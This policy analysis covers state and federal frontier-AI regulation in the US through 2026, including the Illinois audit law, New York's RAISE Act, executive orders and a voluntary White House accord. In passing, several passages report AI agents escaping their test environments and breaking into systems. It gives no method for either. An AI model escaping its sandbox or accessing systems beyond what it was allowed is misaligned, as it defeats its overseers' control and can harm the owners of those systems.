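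In the same week, the super PAC Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections, and the funders of Leading the Future include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of Lapowsky's sources, who disliked Hochul's proposal, guessed from a "gut reaction" that the advertisement had scared her. Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and her spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. The industry's request to copy SB 53 is better evidence of influence, because Hochul's proposal matches that request.

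Leading the Future went on to spend about $8 million against Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Groups that favour AI safety rules, including one that Anthropic backs, spent $19 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, whom Michael Bloomberg had supported with $10 million. The result is poor evidence that voters disliked the RAISE Act, because Lasher was also a sponsor, listed directly after Bores in AGORA's text of the Act.

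The spending may have been aimed mainly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly about "sending a signal". Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had wanted to make him "an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Legislators in Illinois do not seem to have been much deterred. A month before the primary, when the advertisements were already running, they passed a bill that included the audits New York had dropped.

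### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, requires audits of the same large developers that the California and New York laws cover. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The duty to have a safety framework starts on the same day, so the first auditors will have little compliance history to check. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

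Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models, but they do not need a licence. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such specialists. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, though the Act does not define "financial interest". The fee may not depend on the findings, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

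The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the Act. The company can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The Act does not mention access to the models or interviews with staff, both of which Brundage and colleagues consider important.

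The audit covers one section of the Act. That section requires the safety framework, reports on new models and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and it bans misleading statements about those risks. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so auditors do not have to check whether a company has reported every incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, which is broader than the Act's text.

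In the report, the auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe and justify what it removed.

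State officials also receive a redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version on the same grounds. This is a weakness because the Attorney General, who has to enforce the Act, may not be able to see the whole report. Brundage and colleagues thought regulators should get the full report in some cases.

A company that skips its audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty itself, but a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and the report would give the Attorney General evidence of a breach.

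The audit clause is probably based more on earlier bills than on the 2026 paper. It requires companies to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", and Cooley describes New York's abandoned clause in almost the same words. Companies must also keep each report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, the same period that the RAISE Act set for safety protocols. Both provisions may derive from SB 1047, which also required audits. The paper's most distinctive ideas, the assurance levels and the auditor of auditors, do not appear in the Act.

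### Who asked for what in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported different bills in Illinois. The bill OpenAI supported would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes, but the company later said that its blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never backed the shield. The bill Anthropic supported would have made developers liable for catastrophes and for harm to children, according to Fortune (2026). Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that both companies hired lobbyists in the state capital and took part in private negotiations.

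Those negotiations produced SB 315. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier backed a stricter bill that also required companies to have child protection plans for their chatbots. She told Moore she had switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks, but did not say whose they were. Anthropic had supported the House version of the stricter bill, so the child protection rules were probably not its red line. Audits remained in the bill after the same talks, which suggests that neither company was prepared to abandon the bill over them.

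The nonprofit Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53, wanted audits because AI companies "grade their own homework", its policy director, Scott Wisor, told WIRED (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). Brundage and colleagues use almost the same phrase, but the phrase is too common to show that either took it from the other.

Trade groups raised several objections to the audits. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network told a committee that they would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups (Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). This is unconvincing, since only companies that make more than $500 million a year need an auditor. His better argument was that audits would break up the framework that companies wanted the states to share. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would make subjective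 judgements without national standards or certification. Brundage and colleagues see the same gap, but they want policymakers to fill it.

John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that the first version would have let his "next-door neighbor" be an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed six days later, contains the rules on competence, financial interests and the protection of company secrets. The amendments also delayed the framework and audit duties from 2027 to 2028, added fees for large developers and ruled out private lawsuits. Schweikert says that Secure AI Project, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans requested changes, but does not say which changes each requested. The rule on competence clearly addresses Curran's complaint, but any of the four could have requested the other changes.

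The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

### Why audits passed in Illinois

The support of two leading developers is probably the most important difference from California. Anthropic had also supported California's SB 53, but OpenAI (2025) had told the state that national bodies could carry out safety reviews "that a state simply cannot do". By May 2026 OpenAI was endorsing a state bill that required audits. It now sought similar laws in several states, which it says should make a single federal system easier to establish. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls this a "sudden change of heart".

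OpenAI's public statements praised the bill's rules on safety, transparency, incident reporting and accountability but did not mention audits by name. The company may have accepted audits because it wanted the rest of the law. Company support is therefore a better explanation for why audits stayed in the bill than for why they were added. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose partners include Google and Amazon, opposed the bill.

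In Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, said that a group of lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could do the audits. They found small specialist firms and large accounting firms, and "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill", he said of the audit requirement. Wisor expected companies to consider the four biggest accounting firms or research organisations such as METR.

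This is the only direct statement from a legislator about why the duty stayed in, so it deserves some weight. But a shortage of auditors was probably not why California's legislators cut their audits. Those audits would not have started until 2030, which would have given auditors more than four years to prepare, while Illinois allowed about 18 months.

The existing laws made the bill easier to pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws. Companies already had to meet most of its requirements, so there was less to dispute. But existing laws can also be used against audits. Hochul had used California's text to weaken New York's bill, and Kudon argued against the Illinois audits because they departed from the existing template.

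There is least evidence that the incidents of 2026 influenced legislators. In the reported debates, supporters talked mostly about what models could do. Wisor testified that three leading companies had found their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Schweikert also mentions Mythos, which Anthropic had said was too powerful to release to the public. Such warnings may have made legislators more willing to act, but in 2025 California's legislators had heard similar warnings about weapons.

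Speed may also have helped. SB 315 had existed since January 2025, but its sponsors announced the frontier AI text only on 13 May 2026, and the House passed it two weeks later. The Chamber of Progress sent its letter of opposition on the morning of the vote. In California, opponents had almost two months to oppose the audit clause.

### Whether the audits test enough

The audits will check whether companies comply with "their own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. A company could therefore pass by promising very little and keeping its promise. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but lets the company choose those thresholds. An auditor can object if a company has no threshold for help with biological weapons, but probably not if the threshold is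 far too high.

Vague promises cause a similar problem. The Act uses California's word, asking how a company "approaches" each subject, whereas New York's legislators had insisted on asking how it handles the subject in detail. An auditor may find it hard to say whether a company has broken a loosely worded commitment.

The reply is that even a strict promise has little value if nobody checks it. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear mechanism for finding out whether a company follows its framework. The frameworks are public, so researchers can already criticise weak thresholds, but unlike an auditor, they cannot see what happens inside the company. Checking compliance first is also more practical while experts still disagree about what an adequate framework would contain.

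This is a good reason to have the audits, but it does not fully answer the objection. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and the industry's best practice as well as with the company's own policies. An audit limited to compliance might encourage companies to weaken their frameworks, since modest commitments are easier to keep. Outsiders will be able to see whether this happens once the audits begin, because the Act requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

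## Federal policy in the United States since 2025

No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents or hire auditors, though some state laws do. Federal policy on frontier models has rested almost entirely on executive action. A research group's recommendation can become policy quickly this way, because a few officials can adopt it without a vote in Congress, but the next president can reverse it just as quickly.

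### What outlived Executive Order 14110

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which RAND staff had helped to draft. That ended the requirements to report on the largest training runs, model security, red-team tests and large computing clusters.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made companies report every quarter, but it had not finalized the regulation when Biden left office. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because repealing one normally requires the same public process as creating one.

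On 23 January Trump signed another order, which required officials to review the measures that agencies had taken under the old one and to drop or change those that conflicted with the new policy. Work that companies did not mind could therefore continue. The order was a little narrower than *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) suggests in describing it as an instruction to end all of Biden's rules for advanced models.

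Guidance on the risks of generative AI from NIST, the federal standards agency, remained available, though companies had never had to follow it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would focus more on promoting innovation, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). But it kept the institute's most distinctive job, testing models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with their developers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists model evaluations among the steps agencies have since taken.

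The Trump administration reversed the mandatory part of Biden's policy but kept much of the voluntary part. Researchers who design tests for hacking or weapons skills still had an official audience. But the Action Plan also told NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its main guide to AI risk, so researchers who study misinformation or discrimination largely lost theirs.

### Attempts to override state laws

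In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The idea came partly from think tanks. In 2024 Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours free markets, had proposed a "learning period" without new AI rules. Erwin (2024), of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, urged Congress to copy the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which had stopped states from taxing internet access.

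Other policy institutes also argued against the moratorium. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, pointed out that when Congress had previously overridden state rules, such as those on aviation or medical devices, it had replaced them with federal rules, but the moratorium contained none. State legislators also opposed the moratorium in an open letter, which Lawfare published in adapted form. They cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, though this doesn't show that voters wanted states to keep their powers.

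The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

In December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the White House also asked Congress for a statute. Its proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

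Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered more in return for preemption. Their draft Great American AI Act, which Trahan's office published in June 2026, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. States could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), so a future president could not end them unilaterally.

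The bipartisan AI draft answers the Brennan Center's objection to the moratorium, since its federal duties would replace state ones. But a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, its three-year preemption of state laws would probably cover the first two years of Illinois's audits.

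On 2 December 2026 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, in which Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, not the states, must act decisively to control a technology so important to national security and foreign relations. Federal action does not have to preempt state law, because Congress can set a minimum and let states go further. At an earlier event on AI agents that had escaped their test environments, Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about models that companies use internally, according to LawAI.

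### The order of June 2026

In May 2026 the White House prepared an order under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before release. It had invited leading AI executives to the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Newsday reported that Trump postponed the ceremony because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological lead. A consultant cited by PPC Land attributes the delay to objections from industry, including from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

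The version of the order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cut the 90 days to 30. Industry's influence on that number is fairly well documented, but there is no sign that outside researchers had a comparable role.

Under President Trump's executive order, officials use classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the model's developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

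According to PPC Land, this order has the same logic as the one Trump had revoked, since both gave the government an early view of powerful models. But Biden's order required reports about models, while under Trump's the government asks for access to the models themselves and companies can refuse. The new order also selects models by their capabilities instead of by training compute. Many researchers would prefer that in principle, but they cannot check whether the tests pick out the right models because the tests are classified.

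### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Both accounts can be true, because export controls can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. A company that can't reliably identify its foreign users may therefore have to shut a service down for everyone.

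Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration and said the restriction should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026).

An article in Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop the president from imposing a licensing system without authority from Congress. The Commerce Department avoided that problem by using a power that Congress had already given it for another purpose. By late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary scheme licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

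There is no sign that the department consulted outside researchers before it acted. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* criticises the White House for intervening company by company without clear rules. One critic, in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suspected that officials were less worried about the model than angry with Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

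### The secret testing framework

The June order directed officials to decide how the voluntary reviews would work. They finished in August, but the White House still had not published the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complains that technical experts outside the executive branch had no oversight of the process. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but argued that Congress needed the rest to write a law and that sharing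 the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

The government first released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the remaining 30 records, despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that the government cited national security, among other grounds, and that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model.

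Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests themselves, which a developer or an enemy could exploit, than for the terms on which companies take part. Unless researchers can see those terms, they can't tell whether the framework adopts, dilutes or ignores their recommendations.

### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is voluntary and contained four commitments without dates. The companies agreed the dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

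| What each company will do | By |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

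The White House published these dates, but none is a deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. According to the statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording suggests officials had the summer's break-ins by AI agents in mind. Researchers had recommended outside audits well before the accord, but the commitment is voluntary and a company can drop it, so the recommendation has not been adopted in federal law.

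*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials expect securities law to make such commitments effective. A company that misled investors about an audit could face serious consequences. This would protect investors better than it would protect people a model might harm.

The companies were at the December meeting, and the task force planned to stay in close touch with them. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, also planned to ask the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views, but he did not mention researchers. The clearest opening for outside advice is a report on AI risk that the task force has commissioned from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force has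 120 days, so its advice to the president is due in early 2027.

### What groups asked of the Senate

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about a federal AI law. Most were advocacy groups or the lobbying arms of charities. FAR.AI, which tests models for the EU's AI Office, was the clearest example of a research group. The individuals included people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. The letter, ARI (2026), made three main requests and said two other subjects deserved attention. The table matches them to proposals in Congress.

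| Request | Closest proposal | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding safety standards set by government | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Partial: developers must submit their most advanced models for testing before release |
| Mandatory independent evaluations and audits | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Partial: the Energy Department would assess the models |
| A federal minimum that lets states go further | Great American AI Act | Conflicts: bars state laws on model development for three years |
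| Protection for whistleblowers | Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act | Close: bars retaliation against employees |
| Safety rules for children's chatbots | GUARD Act | Close in subject |

The Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the autumn of 2025, comes closest to the letter's main demands, but it has strong opponents. The libertarian magazine Reason argues that it would let the government nationalise a model that officials considered too dangerous. Reason thought the GUARD Act was the Senate AI bill most likely to become law.

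The letter was partly a response to incidents that companies had been slow to disclose, but it did not ask for mandatory incident reports. ARI's president asked for them the next day in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026). He also wanted companies to preserve logs of their agents' actions. METR and Redwood Research had been able to investigate OpenAI's agents only as far as OpenAI allowed, and Carson wanted auditors to have a right of access. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill on reporting AI incidents covers part of what Carson asked for.

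All these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors can introduce them again, but the committees will have to start over.

### The caucus and the new majority

On 19 November Moran, a Republican, and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members, and to seek lasting relationships with outside experts. It also wants to help members who are not on the committees that handle AI.

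Research groups could find the caucus easier to use than a committee hearing, because it is looking for experts and includes members of both parties. But it is an informal group, so it can't amend a bill in committee or demand documents from a company. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a more permanent body, a joint committee of both chambers modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946.

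Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and will choose the committee chairs and most committee staff. Research groups that had built relationships with Republican staff will have to build new ones with some of their successors. Members were already more willing to regulate AI before the election, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick path to a law.

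### Expertise or disagreement

One possible reason Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI is that it lacks expertise. Wandt (2024) recounts that Cruz once said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on the subject. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing in late September 2026, in the Senate's last week before the elections, was a weak one on electricity costs.

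But state legislators usually have fewer staff than members of Congress, and three states have passed frontier AI laws. Illinois's House passed its bill unanimously, and its members probably did not all understand AI better than Congress does. They could build on two existing state laws and did not have to decide whether to override other states' laws. A shortage of expertise also does not favour any particular policy, though Wandt quotes Cruz to argue that Congress should do less.

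Several opponents of a strict law know the subject well. The AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that industry standards should develop from experience and that government vetting could protect the largest companies from competition. Kupor thinks a fixed law would quickly become obsolete. Even supporters of a law disagree about its design. An article published by Brookings called for Congress to act first but dismissed thresholds based on computing power as arbitrary. More briefings would probably not settle these disputes, which are partly about how much to trust companies and government.

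The two September letters suggest the same pattern. R Street and Americans for Prosperity, which usually oppose regulation, signed the first letter, about publishing the testing framework, but not the second, about binding standards. They may not have been asked to sign the second, but signing only the first fits their general views.

New information can still change disagreements. After Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could find flaws in software, the administration moved from removing rules to reviewing models before release. Klare considers the revelation one of the reasons for the change. The information came from a company's announcement rather than a research group's briefing.

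Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, wrote in a post quoted by Newsweek that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it", meaning the technology companies that fund campaigns. Money may well make the disagreement harder to resolve, but it can't explain all of it, since some of the largest AI companies now support regulation.

Disagreement is therefore the better explanation for the lack of a law, though limited expertise probably makes bills slower to write and harder to judge. Preemption may be the hardest dispute to resolve. Trump wants a law that overrides state laws, and the groups behind the September letter want one that doesn't. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warned that preemption could defeat legislation that Congress otherwise needed. If Trump vetoed the groups' version, it would need two-thirds of both chambers to become law. Londono (2026),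 in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the possible veto as a chance to pass lighter rules.
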